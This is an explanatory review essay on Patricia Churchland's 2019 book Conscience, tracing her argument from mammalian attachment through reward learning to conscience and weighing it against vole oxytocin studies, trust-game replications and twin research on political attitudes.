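# Patricia Churchland's Conscience: The Origins of Moral Intuition (2019)

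## What the book argues and how it differs from Braintrust

In *Conscience: The Origins of Moral Intuition* (2019), the philosopher Patricia Churchland tries to explain where people's sense of right and wrong comes from. She argues that mammals evolved to bond with their young and then with others, and that these bonds make them care. Because they care, they learn the norms of their group, the shared standards that members uphold by approval and disapproval. In humans, conscience grows out of that learning, and so does moral intuition, the quick sense that an act is right or wrong, which people feel before they have spelled out any reasons.

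W. W. Norton published the 272-page book on 4 June 2019. PEN America (2020) named it one of five finalists for the PEN/E.O. Wilson Literary Science Writing Award, a $10,000 prize for books that explain the physical or biological sciences to lay readers. According to the E.O. Wilson Foundation (2020), the winner was *Mama's Last Hug* by Frans de Waal, a primatologist whose work Churchland draws on.

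Churchland grew up on a farm in British Columbia, studied philosophy there and at Pittsburgh and Oxford, and taught at the University of Manitoba before moving to the University of California San Diego in 1984. At Manitoba she grew frustrated with learning anatomy from books, so she talked her way into the medical school, where she dissected a human brain and joined the neurologists on their weekly rounds. She tells the story in her autobiographical chapter *Patricia Smith Churchland* (2024).

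Churchland began using the word "neurophilosophy" in those years as a joke about herself. It became her name for applying neuroscience to philosophical questions, and the title of her first book in 1986. She told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast in 2019 that part of what drew her to this work was research on split-brain patients. Surgeons had separated the two halves of these patients' brains to stop epileptic seizures from spreading, and afterwards one half could be aware of something while the other was not. She reasoned that if cutting nerve fibres can divide consciousness, there is little point in debating in the abstract whether the mind is separate from the brain. Many philosophers disagreed, saying that the mind is like software and that nobody needs to understand the hardware to use a word processor. Churchland replied that the comparison fails because learning physically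 changes the connections between neurons.

Churchland came late to the study of morality. As a student, she found that it reminded her of going to church. In 2007 she heard a lecture on the difference in brain chemistry that explains why one species of vole bonds for life and another does not. Her two main books on morality, *Braintrust* (2011) and *Conscience*, both build on that lecture.

### What Churchland means by "conscience"

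Churchland's working definition, quoted in the New York Journal of Books' *Conscience*, is that conscience is a person's own judgment of right and wrong, which "typically, but not always" follows a standard of some group the person feels attached to. Feelings push the person in a general direction, and judgment turns the push into a particular act. Without the words "not always", conscience would be the same as conformity, and nobody could condemn their own group's practices on grounds of conscience, as Churchland insists people sometimes must.

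The word "conscience" comes from the Latin *con scientia*, which Churchland glosses in the book as "knowledge of the community standards." She gave Carroll a narrower meaning, knowledge of what the law expects of you. She also told him that she doubts how much the word matters. The Greeks argued about ethics for hundreds of years without it, she said, and linguists have noticed that people mostly use it when something has gone wrong, as in "Shouldn't your conscience be bothering you?" She put it in her title because it points readers to what interests her, which is moral understanding and the instincts and brain circuits beneath it. Her claim about the Greeks is weaker than she makes it sound, since playwrights of the fifth century BCE already wrote about people's awareness of the moral side of their own conduct. But this matters little to her argument, because she is explaining a capacity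 that could be older than any name for it.

Churchland's account competes with a religious one, held by Martin Luther, in which the Holy Spirit writes moral truths on the human heart. Her main objection is that conscientious people, even siblings and couples, "frequently differ on what their conscience bids them do", as she writes in a passage quoted in Wheat & Tares' *You, Your Conscience and the Light of Christ* (2019). A believer can answer that God speaks clearly and people mishear, but then they need something other than conscience to tell who heard correctly. In her autobiography she adds the dilemma from Plato's *Euthyphro*. If an act is right only because the gods say so, rightness is arbitrary, and if the gods say so because it is right, their saying so doesn't explain what makes it right.

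She is just as doubtful that conscience is a faculty of pure reason. Immanuel Kant held that reason could discover moral rules that bind everyone. Churchland groups him with utilitarians, who judge acts by the total happiness they produce, because they also claim to have found one basic rule by reasoning. She sides with the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that people are naturally sensitive to one another and that reason guides this "moral sentiment" but is not its source. She still gives reflection a role, describing conscience near the end of her sixth chapter as a "brain construct" that "joins forces with reflection and imagination" and that bad habits and bad company can distort.

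Her definition leaves the content of conscience open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on conscience compares it to an empty box that can hold any moral content, since one doctor can cite conscience for refusing to perform abortions and another for performing them. Churchland would accept most of that comparison. Her book is largely about how conscience arises and how a group gives it content.

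### The chain from attachment to conscience

In *Conscience* (2019), Churchland summarizes her argument as "Attachment begets caring; caring begets conscience." The full argument includes a step that this summary omits, the learning of norms.

Attachment, the first link, is a lasting bond that makes an animal seek another's company and care about its welfare. All animals have circuits that use pain and pleasure to keep them fed and out of danger. On Churchland's account, these circuits were adapted in mammals to care for the young as well, so that a mother suffers when her infants are away from her and feels pleasure when they are close and warm. In some species, attachment then extended to mates, kin and friends.

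Caring about others changes what can count as a reward, and the rest of the argument depends on this. An animal has no reason to mind the disapproval of others unless it cares about them. A child who is attached to her parents minds their disapproval very much, so her reward system can absorb the family's norms. This system consists of the brain circuits that register how good or bad outcomes are and so change later behaviour. The child imitates, enjoys approval and hates disapproval. In time, just thinking about stealing makes her anxious, and thinking about comforting a friend pleases her. She has these feelings even when no one is watching, and they are the beginnings of a conscience.

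If mammals felt no need to belong, Churchland writes in a passage that The Agonist's *Conscience* (2019) quotes, "moral responsibility would have no foothold". This makes attachment a necessary condition for moral responsibility, a more modest and more plausible claim than "begets" suggests. Some voles pair for life, but nobody credits them with a human conscience, so the much greater human capacity for learning must explain much of the difference. Attachment also does not determine which norms a person learns. In Edge's *The Nature of Moral Motivation*, Churchland admits that researchers do not understand well how the social platform, the reward system and the knowledge of norms combine so that a person knows to lie in one situation and not in another.

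The book's nine parts follow the chain fairly closely, then turn to its consequences. Where no source describes a part directly, the table marks the entry as an inference from the part's title and position.

| Part | Place in the argument |
|---|---|
| Wired to care (introduction) | Defines conscience; contrasts social mammals with a salamander that lays its eggs and leaves |
| The snuggle for survival | How mammals came to care for helpless young (inferred) |
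| Getting attached | Oxytocin, voles and the bonds between animals |
| Learning and getting along | How the reward system learns from experience (inferred) |
| Norms and values | How shared standards arise and take hold (inferred) |
| I'm just that way | Personality, twin studies and political attitudes (inferred) |
| Conscience and its anomalies | Psychopathy, where conscience is missing, and scrupulosity, where it is overactive |
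| What's love got to do with it? | Against moral rules from religion or pure reason |
| The practical side | What helps people act well, and how to improve criminal justice |

Churchland holds that science cannot determine what is right or wrong, but that it can "help us to understand why we care and how conscience emerged" (quoted from the book in Prospect's *Out of mind*, 2019). She told Carroll that no amount of knowledge about the brain could show utilitarianism to be correct. In her view, scientists can bring facts to a debate over logging old forests, but their opinions about what to do count for no more than anyone else's.

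Churchland does accept that biology excludes some moral rules. People could not live by a rule requiring them to boil and eat every firstborn child, because parents are not built that way. The example is uncontroversial because nobody proposes such a rule, and she concedes that everybody already knows the general point. The biological limits also seem loose, since many societies have tolerated the abandonment of newborns. They give very little help with questions that divide people now, such as abortion or war.

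### What changed after *Braintrust*

Much of this was already in *Braintrust* (2011). In its introduction, Churchland describes morality as a scheme for social behaviour shaped by four interlocking brain processes. The first is caring, which begins with attachment to kin and friends. The second is recognising the mental states of others, which lets an animal predict what they will do. The third is solving social problems, such as how to divide scarce food or settle a land dispute. The fourth is learning social practices by reward and punishment, imitation, trial and error, and analogy. Petrenko (2012), reviewing *Braintrust* in a philosophy journal, summarises the book in the same four terms.

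*Conscience* keeps the core of the biology in *Braintrust* (2011) and continues its philosophy. Both books give a central role to oxytocin, a signalling molecule made in the hypothalamus that affects birth, nursing, stress and social bonding. Both describe care for offspring as an extension of care for oneself, an idea Churchland had already expressed with the phrase "me and mine" in *Morality and the Mammalian Brain*, her 2010 Gifford Lecture at Edinburgh. She relies on Hume and rejects universal rules in both books; the relevant chapter of *Braintrust* is titled "Not as a rule". The earlier book also addresses conscience, since its publisher's summary ends an account of how brains adjust to local customs with "conscience molded, and moral intuitions instilled".

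Churchland set the same limit on science in *Braintrust*. She argued there that although nobody can logically deduce an "ought" from facts, people work out what they ought to do all the time, much as someone with a toothache works out that they ought to see a dentist. Petrenko objected that she never explains how people do this in morals, and that the hard part is justifying a moral conclusion rather than explaining how people reach it. The limit set in *Conscience* does not remove that difficulty.

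The evolutionary story in *Conscience* was not new in 2019. In outline, warm-blooded animals need far more food, which favoured brains that could learn, and brains that learn a great deal start out immature, so the infants need care. Carroll noticed how much weight *Conscience* puts on this sequence. Pazhoohi (2018), in a review of *Braintrust*, had complained that the earlier book explains how brains produce caring but neglects why morality evolved at all. But Churchland says in her autobiography that she published the warm-blood story in *Braintrust* and developed it in *Touching a Nerve* (2013). A 2016 address posted on her website (Churchland, 2020) also briefly covers the cortex, the helpless infants and the caring mothers. At most, the story became more prominent in *Conscience*, as its place near the front of the book suggests.

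In the autobiography, Churchland singles out only one feature of *Conscience*, its "extended discussion of within-species variability", meaning how members of one species differ from each other. This is the best guide to what changed from *Braintrust*, which is mostly about what social mammals have in common. She wrote in the introduction to *Braintrust* that she wanted to understand variation in social temperament, and Petrenko reports that the book has some material on it, including a variant of the oxytocin receptor gene linked to differences in sociability. But *Braintrust* has no chapter on temperament, and she says outright in it that culture is "not my focus". A book about conscience needs to say more about such differences, because consciences clash. The description of *Braintrust* on Churchland's website opens with the questions of what morality is and where it comes from, while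 the one for *Conscience* opens with the fact that what one group calls right another dismisses as wrong.

Most of the other additions serve that purpose. Reward learning was one item on the 2011 list of four; by 2019 it seems to have a chapter, and the New York Journal of Books review describes a substantial treatment of dopamine and serotonin, two of the brain's chemical messengers. The review also reports twin studies and research on the brains of conservatives and liberals. Churchland's chapter plan for *Braintrust* mentions neither, and it has no chapter on psychopathy or scrupulosity. She may well touch on these subjects in the earlier book, so it is safest to say only that they get more space in *Conscience*.

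*Conscience* appears to give some topics less attention than *Braintrust* did. *Braintrust* has a chapter on how people attribute thoughts to others, and no chapter title in *Conscience* corresponds to it. Churchland may also have become less enthusiastic about oxytocin. Petrenko says she cited an experiment in which people who had inhaled the hormone sent 17 percent more money to a partner in a trust game. In *Conscience*, Prospect reports, she attacks the "self-promoters" on the "oxytocin bandwagon" who offered it as a cure for shyness, obesity and congressional deadlock.

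The change hardest to reconcile with *Braintrust* concerns genes. In that book, Churchland devoted a chapter to warning readers against claims that a gene is "for" a social behaviour. According to Petrenko, she required such claims to show a strong association in every environment and a short, well-understood pathway from the gene to the trait. In 2019 she uses twin studies to argue that genes influence political attitudes. The two positions are compatible, because a twin study estimates how much of the variation in a trait goes with genetic differences and does not identify any gene. But it does not identify a pathway either, so by her 2011 standard most of the explanation is still missing.

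## How care for infants became care for others

Churchland thinks morality began with a problem about food. In her 2016 address to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she said the changes that led to mammalian social life were "all about food" and not about altruism as such.

### From warm blood to maternal care

Churchland told Carroll that warm-blooded reptiles appeared about 250 million years ago. They could feed at night, while insects and cold-blooded reptiles were sluggish until the sun came up. But a warm-blooded animal has to eat about ten times as much, gram for gram, as a cold-blooded one.

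Being clever helps an animal find that much food, and Churchland sees two ways to become clever. Genes can build in a response for every situation, but such an animal can't adapt when its surroundings change, because genes change only over many generations. An animal can also learn. On her account, mammals greatly expanded the learning mechanisms they had inherited, and the cortex, the sheet of nerve cells that covers the older parts of the brain, made this possible.

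Brains learn by building new connections, so a brain that will learn a great deal must form most of its connections after birth. Carroll suggested that infants are born with immature brains because bigger ones don't fit through the birth canal, and Churchland replied that there are also deeper developmental reasons. Such infants could not survive alone, and usually the only adult nearby was the mother. Natural selection adapted mothers' circuits for self-care, in the hypothalamus and brain stem, and connected them to the cortex, so that an infant's distress became painful to its mother too.

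It is well established that warm-blooded animals burn several times as much energy as cold-blooded animals of the same size, that rats learn far more than frogs, and that every mammalian mother feeds her young on milk. But the causal order is conjecture, and Churchland calls the step from hunger to learning a hypothesis. Nobody can check directly which change came first, because maternal feelings don't fossilize. Some biologists reverse the order and propose that warm blood evolved because it helped parents to warm and feed their young.

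Living animals fit her sequence only loosely. Birds support it best, because they became warm-blooded separately from mammals and most also learn well and look after their young. But foals and guinea pigs can walk within hours of birth and still need their mothers, so an immature brain cannot be the only reason for maternal care. Alligators are cold-blooded but guard their young, and Churchland says nobody knows whether their care evolved independently.

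Her account of conscience could be right even if she is wrong about this history. It depends on mothers caring for their young through evolved circuits of pain and pleasure, and there is experimental evidence that they do. In the discovery she considers most basic, oxytocin injected into the brain of a virgin sheep makes her treat a lamb as her own, nudging it to suckle and huddling over it. In some species, the same injection makes males behave like fathers. So the adult brain already contains circuits for parental care, and a chemical signal can switch them on.

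### From offspring to mates, kin and friends

Once those circuits existed, Churchland argues, small changes could extend them to other animals. How far they extend depends on the species. Only the mother looks after bear cubs, while mouse fathers often help, and beavers pair for life and raise their young together. Humans form strong attachments to mates, kin and friends, and sometimes to others well beyond them. A person's brain still distinguishes other people from itself, she said in the address, but when someone they are attached to is in trouble, the caring circuits become active and make them willing to make sacrifices to help.

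Extending care from infants to mates is a bigger step than "small changes" suggests. Only about 4 percent of mammal species form lasting pairs, according to *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025). All mammalian mothers have the caring circuits, so the circuits alone cannot explain why only a few species extended that care to mates. Churchland told Carroll there is some evidence that solitary mammals suppress a sociability they would otherwise have, because their way of life requires them to be alone. That would help explain the difference, but the ecological reasons would still have to be worked out for each species.

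Animals can also form bonds by routes other than the mammalian one. Related chemistry supports bonds in fish, which are cold-blooded and have no cortex like a mammal's. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which drugs that block oxytocin's receptors made monogamous cichlids less affectionate towards potential mates.

It is also unclear whether care spread from infants to mates first and friends later. Annaliese Beery, a neuroscientist at UC Berkeley, suspects that in rodents friendship came before monogamy. Sanders reports for the university that in her laboratory's early trials, most vole species preferred familiar companions of their own sex, but only a couple of those species are monogamous. If she is right, Churchland's sequence needs reordering, though friendship could still have grown out of maternal care.

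For animals closer to humans, Churchland relies on de Waal and another primatologist, Shirley Strum. She says in an Undark interview, *On Neuroscience and Morality*, that their studies showed primates enjoying each other's company, responding to the suffering of kin, sharing food and cooperating. She thinks the same was almost certainly true of *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, who lived in stable groups and used fire and stone tools. The observations of living primates are good evidence that the foundations of human social behaviour are older than humans. They do not show that those foundations came from maternal care, since group-living animals could benefit from cooperating for other reasons, such as defence against predators.

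Churchland also follows de Waal in thinking that animals feel a kind of guilt, and gives the example of a dog that hunches and skulks off when its owner catches it misbehaving. This is weaker evidence, because owners can produce the same look by scolding a dog that has done nothing wrong. The dog may be reacting to its owner's anger rather than to its own conduct.

### Why some voles pair for life

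Churchland's main evidence about how attachment works comes from voles. Prairie voles and montane voles look alike, weigh about the same and have similar numbers of young. But prairie voles stay together for life after they first mate, and the male guards the nest, brings the female food and huddles over the pups. Montane voles separate after mating. A lecture on this difference by the neuroscientist Larry Young drew Churchland to the study of morality. She told Carroll she was astonished that "something as simple as receptor density" could be at the centre of monogamy.

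Oxytocin affects a cell only if the cell has receptors for it, which are proteins that oxytocin binds to. In prairie voles, these receptors are dense in parts of the reward system, including the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain. In montane voles, they are concentrated in areas that control innate sexual behaviour, according to the review *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*. Churchland describes a similar contrast for vasopressin, which differs from oxytocin in only two of its nine amino acids.

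Two species can differ in many ways, so this correlation does not show that the receptors cause the bonding. Researchers therefore altered the signalling in prairie voles and measured the effect on partner preference. In the usual test, they tether a vole's partner in one part of an enclosure and a stranger of the opposite sex in another, then record which one the free-moving vole huddles with.

The review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* summarises the main results. Females whose ovaries had been removed came to prefer a particular male after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains, unless they also received an oxytocin-blocking drug at the same time. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens were more affectionate towards their partners. In males, blocking vasopressin receptors before mating could prevent both the preference for the partner and the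 usual aggression towards strangers. *The neural circuits of monogamous behavior* cites an experiment in which researchers strengthened partner preference in a non-monogamous vole species by adding vasopressin receptors to the ventral pallidum, part of the reward system.

Raising oxytocin signalling promoted bonding and blocking it prevented bonding, so the receptors seemed to be a cause. Churchland told Carroll that bonding between mates is "critically dependent on oxytocin receptors". She agreed when he suggested that monogamy appears and disappears as experimenters raise and lower the signalling, though she had also said that the receptors were probably not the only factor.

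Even in 2019 there were reasons to doubt that receptor density explained monogamy so simply. The 2015 review *Vasopressin Proves Es-sense-tial* noted that nobody had found a consistent difference in vasopressin receptors between monogamous and non-monogamous species. *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles* (2018) compared males within one species and found no correlation between the density of these receptors and preference for a partner.

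### Stress, opioids and cannabinoids

Oxytocin is much older than mammals. Churchland explains its social role partly through stress, and told Carroll that oxytocin goes down when stress hormones go up, and vice versa. A mother whose pups are safe has high oxytocin and feels good about tending them, but a cat sniffing around the nest raises her stress hormones and changes her behaviour. Animals that feel safe can also tolerate each other and cooperate.

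The seesaw comparison is too simple, because stressful events can also trigger the release of oxytocin. But there is good evidence that oxytocin and stress are connected. Male prairie voles become passive after losing their partners, and the separation reduces their oxytocin production and the number of oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens. According to the review *Role of oxytocin in the control of stress and food intake*, infusing oxytocin there reverses the passivity. The voles' response to separation is close to what Churchland means by social pain.

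She attributes the pleasures of attachment mostly to other molecules, the opioids and cannabinoids that the brain makes itself, which are related to the street drugs. She credits the cannabinoids with much of the pleasure of picking up a crying baby and feeling it settle, and she considers the opioids critical to bonds between parents and offspring and among members of a community. She cites no experiments for this in the interview, so these claims carry less weight than what she says about voles. Carroll asked whether a mind copied to a computer would lack this chemistry, and she replied that she did not see how anyone could do it at this stage.

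### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Four years after *Conscience* appeared, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues reported a much more direct test in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023). They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on single-cell embryos to breed three lines of prairie voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the oxytocin receptor. A radioactive tracer that normally binds to the receptor did not bind in these animals' brains.

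The researchers housed each vole with a normal vole of the opposite sex for seven days and then gave it the partner preference test. They tested 106 voles without the receptor across the three lines. In every line, both males and females spent more time huddling with their partners than with strangers, much as normal voles did. Most groups also attacked strangers more than partners, although males in one line showed no significant difference.

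These voles also looked after their young. Mothers and fathers without the receptor spent as much time in the nest and in contact with their pups as normal parents did. The comparison used groups of five to ten animals. But in both lines tested, fewer pups per litter survived to weaning, and the survivors weighed less, probably because oxytocin helps to release milk. In mice, every pup born to a mother without the receptor dies within a day.

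Later experiments looked for subtler effects, mainly by giving the voles less time to bond. Sharma and colleagues tested them after the shortest period in which normal voles form a preference, six hours for females and five days for males. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, and also recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens through implanted optical fibres. Alexis Black, Beery and colleagues studied friendships between voles of the same sex in *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*.

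| Bond | Time together | Voles without the receptor |
|---|---|---|
| Female with a mate | 6 hours | No preference for the partner (Sharma and colleagues); clear preference (Long and colleagues) |
| Male with a mate | 5 days | No preference as a group (Sharma and colleagues); 5 of 9 preferred the partner and 3 the stranger (Long and colleagues) |
| Either sex with a mate | 7 days | Preference like that of normal voles (Berendzen and colleagues) |
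| Same-sex companion | 24 hours | No preference, unlike normal voles (Sanders) |
| Same-sex companion | Up to a week | Preference in most cases (Sanders) |

The results for females after six hours conflict, as do those on strangers. Sharma and colleagues found that females without the receptor huddled more with unfamiliar males than normal females did, but Long and colleagues found that they avoided unfamiliar males. Both papers come from Devanand Manoli's laboratory at UC San Francisco, and both used small groups; Long and colleagues had ten females without the receptor and eight normal ones. The delay is therefore better supported for males and for friendships than for females with their mates.

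Friendships between voles without the oxytocin receptor were also fragile. Black and her colleagues put pairs of long-standing companions into connected chambers with other voles. Normal voles stayed near their companions at first and mingled later, but those without the receptor mingled at once. In another test, the voles had to press a lever to reach another vole. Normal females worked harder for a friend or a mate than for a stranger, whereas females without the receptor did so only for a mate. Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom voles are social with more than how social they are. That may understate the loss, because the paper also reports that voles without the receptor found company in general less rewarding.

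Voles born without the oxytocin receptor still bond, which is puzzling because drugs that block oxytocin prevented bonding. Berendzen and colleagues point out that the drugs may also have acted on other receptors. Or the brain may compensate when a gene is missing from conception, which is why Zoe Donaldson, a vole researcher outside the team, says in The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* that such results need "a pinch of salt". Black and her colleagues measured less oxytocin than normal in the nucleus accumbens, so the voles do not compensate by releasing more of it, but the remaining oxytocin could still act through vasopressin receptors. Long and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that oxytocin speeds up bonding but is not strictly necessary for it.

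Churchland's statement to Undark that oxytocin "turns out to be essential for attachment" is therefore too strong. Voles can form pairs and care for their pups without the receptor, which also contradicts her claim that bonding depends critically on it. She could still be right that oxytocin is essential, if it works through vasopressin receptors, but nobody has shown this. Her more cautious statement, that oxytocin is a significant part of the story, holds up well.

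Churchland's broader argument is mostly unaffected, because it requires attachment to rest on evolved brain circuits but doesn't require any one molecule to control them. Long and colleagues found that, in females, activity in the nucleus accumbens changed as a bond formed whether or not the receptor worked, which supports a link between attachment and the reward system. But the explanation of attachment no longer has the simplicity that impressed Churchland in Young's lecture.

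In the friendship experiments, normal voles were more hostile to strangers than voles without the oxytocin receptor, which also complicates the idea that care spread outwards. Oxytocin seems to help an animal favour its companions as well as care for them. That fits the partiality to family and friends that Churchland defends later in the book, but it doesn't explain why humans sometimes care about people far outside their circle.

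### Oxytocin and trust in humans

Churchland was more careful about humans. In the 2016 address, she said the similarity of mammalian brains "invites the conjecture" that the story applies to people, but researchers know much less about oxytocin in the human brain. Oxytocin breaks down quickly and does not pass easily from the blood into the brain, so a nasal spray is a poor way to deliver it. These doubts explain her scorn in *Conscience* for the "oxytocin bandwagon", which later trials have mostly justified. According to Berendzen and colleagues, giving oxytocin to people with psychiatric conditions that affect social attachment has had mixed results.

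The best-known claim about oxytocin in humans is that it increases trust, and Churchland had cited it in *Braintrust*. The claim came from a trust game in which one player decides how much money to send to a second, the experimenters multiply the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Another experiment measured trust by how securely people closed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015), Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues repeated the envelope experiment twice and found no significant effect. Their samples were big enough to rule out a large effect but not a small one.

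In 2020 a team ran a stronger test, which its members discuss in Declerck, Boone and colleagues' *Oxytocin and Trust*. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data, so they could not adjust their hypothesis to fit the results, and the experiment had a better than 95 percent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. Oxytocin did not increase trust among players who had briefly met before the game. Among players who had not met, it seemed to increase trust in those who were least trusting to begin with, but the researchers had not planned that analysis and said the result needed confirmation.

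Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, then tested this in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (2026). They recruited 359 men who had scored as distrustful on a questionnaire and had them play the game anonymously. Those who received oxytocin showed about 15 percent more trust. This is good evidence for an effect in distrustful men, though the University of Zurich notes that the team did not investigate how it works or whether it occurs in women. The result also bears only distantly on Churchland's argument, because sending money to an anonymous stranger in a single game is very different from being attached to someone.

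## How people learn norms and why their consciences differ

Attachment makes people want to be on good terms with others, but they have to learn how. They do so through the reward system, from what Churchland calls "the pleasure of social approval and the pain of social disapproval" (*Conscience*, quoted in Kirkus Reviews).

### Learning from approval and disapproval

Parents frown at a lie and smile at a thank-you, and each reaction slightly changes how the child feels about doing the same thing again. The norms a child has to learn include rules against theft and promise-breaking, as well as rules about how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*.

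Textbooks describe this kind of learning with a simple rule. The rule and the example below are standard illustrations and do not come from Churchland's book.

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The "value" is how rewarding the child expects an act to be, and the learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a single experience changes that expectation. Suppose a girl sees nothing good in sharing, so its value for her starts at 0. Her father praises her each time she shares. If the praise counts as a reward of 1 and her learning rate is 0.2, the value rises like this:

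| Time praised | Old value | Reward − old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |

The steps get smaller because she learns from the difference between what she gets and what she expected. Once she fully expects praise, receiving it teaches her nothing. Neuroscientists take this rule seriously because some dopamine neurons behave similarly. In monkeys, these cells fire strongly when juice arrives unexpectedly and hardly respond to juice the animal has learned to expect.

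The same arithmetic creates a difficulty for Churchland. If the father stops praising, the reward drops to 0 and the value falls from 0.488 to about 0.39 the next time the girl shares. After enough unnoticed sharing, it would be close to zero again. But a conscience is supposed to keep working when nobody is watching, so something has to replace the praise. For sharing, attachment could do this well, since a girl who cares about her friend enjoys the friend's pleasure whether or not an adult sees. It works less well for norms that benefit nobody she knows, such as filling in a tax form honestly, where she would have to imagine other people's disapproval and feel bad about it.

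Children also pick up norms that nobody has rewarded them for following. In experiments by the psychologist Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues, three-year-olds watched an adult play a simple game, and many protested when a puppet then played it differently. Churchland can explain how they learned the game, because she counts imitation among the ways people learn social practices. But a theory about what each child finds rewarding needs some addition to explain why children so young enforce norms on others.

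The rule works equally well for bad norms. If the father praised his daughter for mocking a classmate, the numbers in the table would be the same. According to a review excerpted on Book Marks, Churchland admits that a system based on approval and shame is open to abuse.

### Inuit song duels

Churchland thinks groups develop norms that suit the conditions they live in. She gave Carroll the example of the song duel among the Inuit of the nineteenth century. When two men fell out, often over a woman, each had a day or so to compose a song about the other, usually a nasty one. Everyone then gathered in the igloo to hear the men sing, and after that the quarrel was supposed to be over. Churchland explains that these were small groups "living on the knife edge of survival" and could not risk having their hunters kill each other. She doubts that their moral system would have worked in Paris at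 the same time.

The explanation is reasonable, but a custom can be useful without having arisen for that reason. Song duels also didn't always keep the peace, since early explorers recorded many killings in some Inuit communities. Other peoples in equally harsh places settled quarrels differently, so harsh conditions limit which norms will work but don't determine which one a group adopts.

The song duel also probably has little to do with conscience. It takes place in front of the whole group, who can see whether the two men keep the peace afterwards. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Conscience in the Web of Culture* suggests that people in a small hunter-gatherer camp, where everybody sees what the others are doing, probably don't need conscience at all. On that view, people came to need it strongly when they began to form networks beyond the local group and had to respect the property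 and mates of people they rarely met. Churchland could reply that people who grow up under constant watch learn to watch themselves. But her example is better evidence that norms vary with circumstances than that people internalize them.

### Experience and temperament

People who learn the same norms through approval and disapproval can still disagree about right and wrong. Churchland told Undark that this is because they have different experiences and "very deep differences in temperament". People vary in how outgoing, anxious and willing to take risks they are, and these traits affect how they deal with one another and so how they judge right and wrong. Experience also changes the connections between individual neurons, so two people whose brains have the same overall layout can reach different conclusions.

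The learning rule helps show how this could happen. If two brothers get the same mild scolding for lying, the anxious one might feel it as a reward of −1 and the easygoing one as −0.3. With the same learning rate as before, three scoldings would lower the value of lying to about −0.49 for the anxious boy and −0.15 for his brother. Their parents would have taught them the same norm in the same way, but the anxious one would feel much worse about a white lie.

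In the 1990s the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska followed children from toddlerhood and found that fearful ones developed a stronger conscience when their mothers disciplined them gently. Gentle discipline made little difference to fearless children, but a secure and responsive relationship with their mothers did help them. This fits Churchland's account well, because it suggests that attachment can lead to conscience even in children who hardly mind disapproval.

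### The heritability of political attitudes

Kirkus Reviews reports that Churchland was surprised to learn how strongly personality runs in families. Studies of twins have found genetic influences on extroversion, openness, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. She warns that hundreds of genes are involved and that the environment can strongly affect these traits. The book makes a similar claim about political attitudes. Undark puts their heritability at 40 to 50 percent, meaning that this share of the variation within a population is associated with genetic differences.

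Researchers get such figures by comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up in the same home. So if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, the simplest explanation is their greater genetic similarity.

Suppose researchers give many pairs of twins a questionnaire about political issues, and the scores correlate at 0.65 for identical twins and 0.43 for fraternal twins, which are realistic figures. The difference, 0.22, reflects only half of the genetic influence because fraternal twins share the other half. Doubling it gives a heritability of 44 percent. Researchers attribute the rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.65 − 0.44 = 0.21, to what twins share by growing up together. The remaining 0.35 covers whatever makes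 identical twins differ, including separate experiences and errors in the questionnaire.

The method assumes that parents, friends and teachers treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. If they treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect the twins' politics, the estimate is too high. People also tend to marry people who share their politics, which makes fraternal twins more genetically similar than the method assumes and lowers the estimate. Researchers still disagree about how much these problems matter, so 40 to 50 percent is a rough figure.

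Heritability describes differences between people, so even an exact figure would not mean that genes determine 44 percent of any one person's opinions. Heritability also changes when people's circumstances change. If every child had the same upbringing and experiences, all the remaining differences would be genetic and heritability would rise to 100 percent, although nobody's genes had changed. A heritable attitude can still be easy to change. Public opinion on gay marriage has shifted within a generation, too quickly for genetic change to be the reason.

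Political attitudes are also only an indirect measure of conscience, since someone's views on taxes and gun control reveal little about whether they would return a lost wallet. The twin studies support Churchland's claim that people brought up alike can differ partly for genetic reasons. She supposes that the genes work through temperament, but the studies don't show this.

### Disgust, brain scans and politics

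*Conscience* also covers research on differences between the brains of conservatives and liberals. The evidence for these differences is weaker than the New York Journal of Books review implies when it calls them "marked."

*Nonpolitical Images Evoke Neural Predictors of Political Ideology* (Ahn, Kishida and colleagues, 2014) is a widely reported study from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Read Montague. The researchers scanned the brains of 83 people in Virginia while they looked at 20 disgusting, 20 threatening, 20 pleasant and 20 neutral pictures. Afterwards the participants rated the pictures and answered questions about their politics. The researchers divided them into liberals, moderates and conservatives, left out the moderates, and used a computer to search for patterns of brain activity that distinguished liberals from conservatives.

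Only the disgusting pictures produced such a pattern. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how disgusting they rated the pictures, but their brains responded differently. In a press release, *Liberal or conservative?* (2014), the journal's publisher said these responses could predict "with 95 percent to 98 percent accuracy" how a person would answer the political questions.

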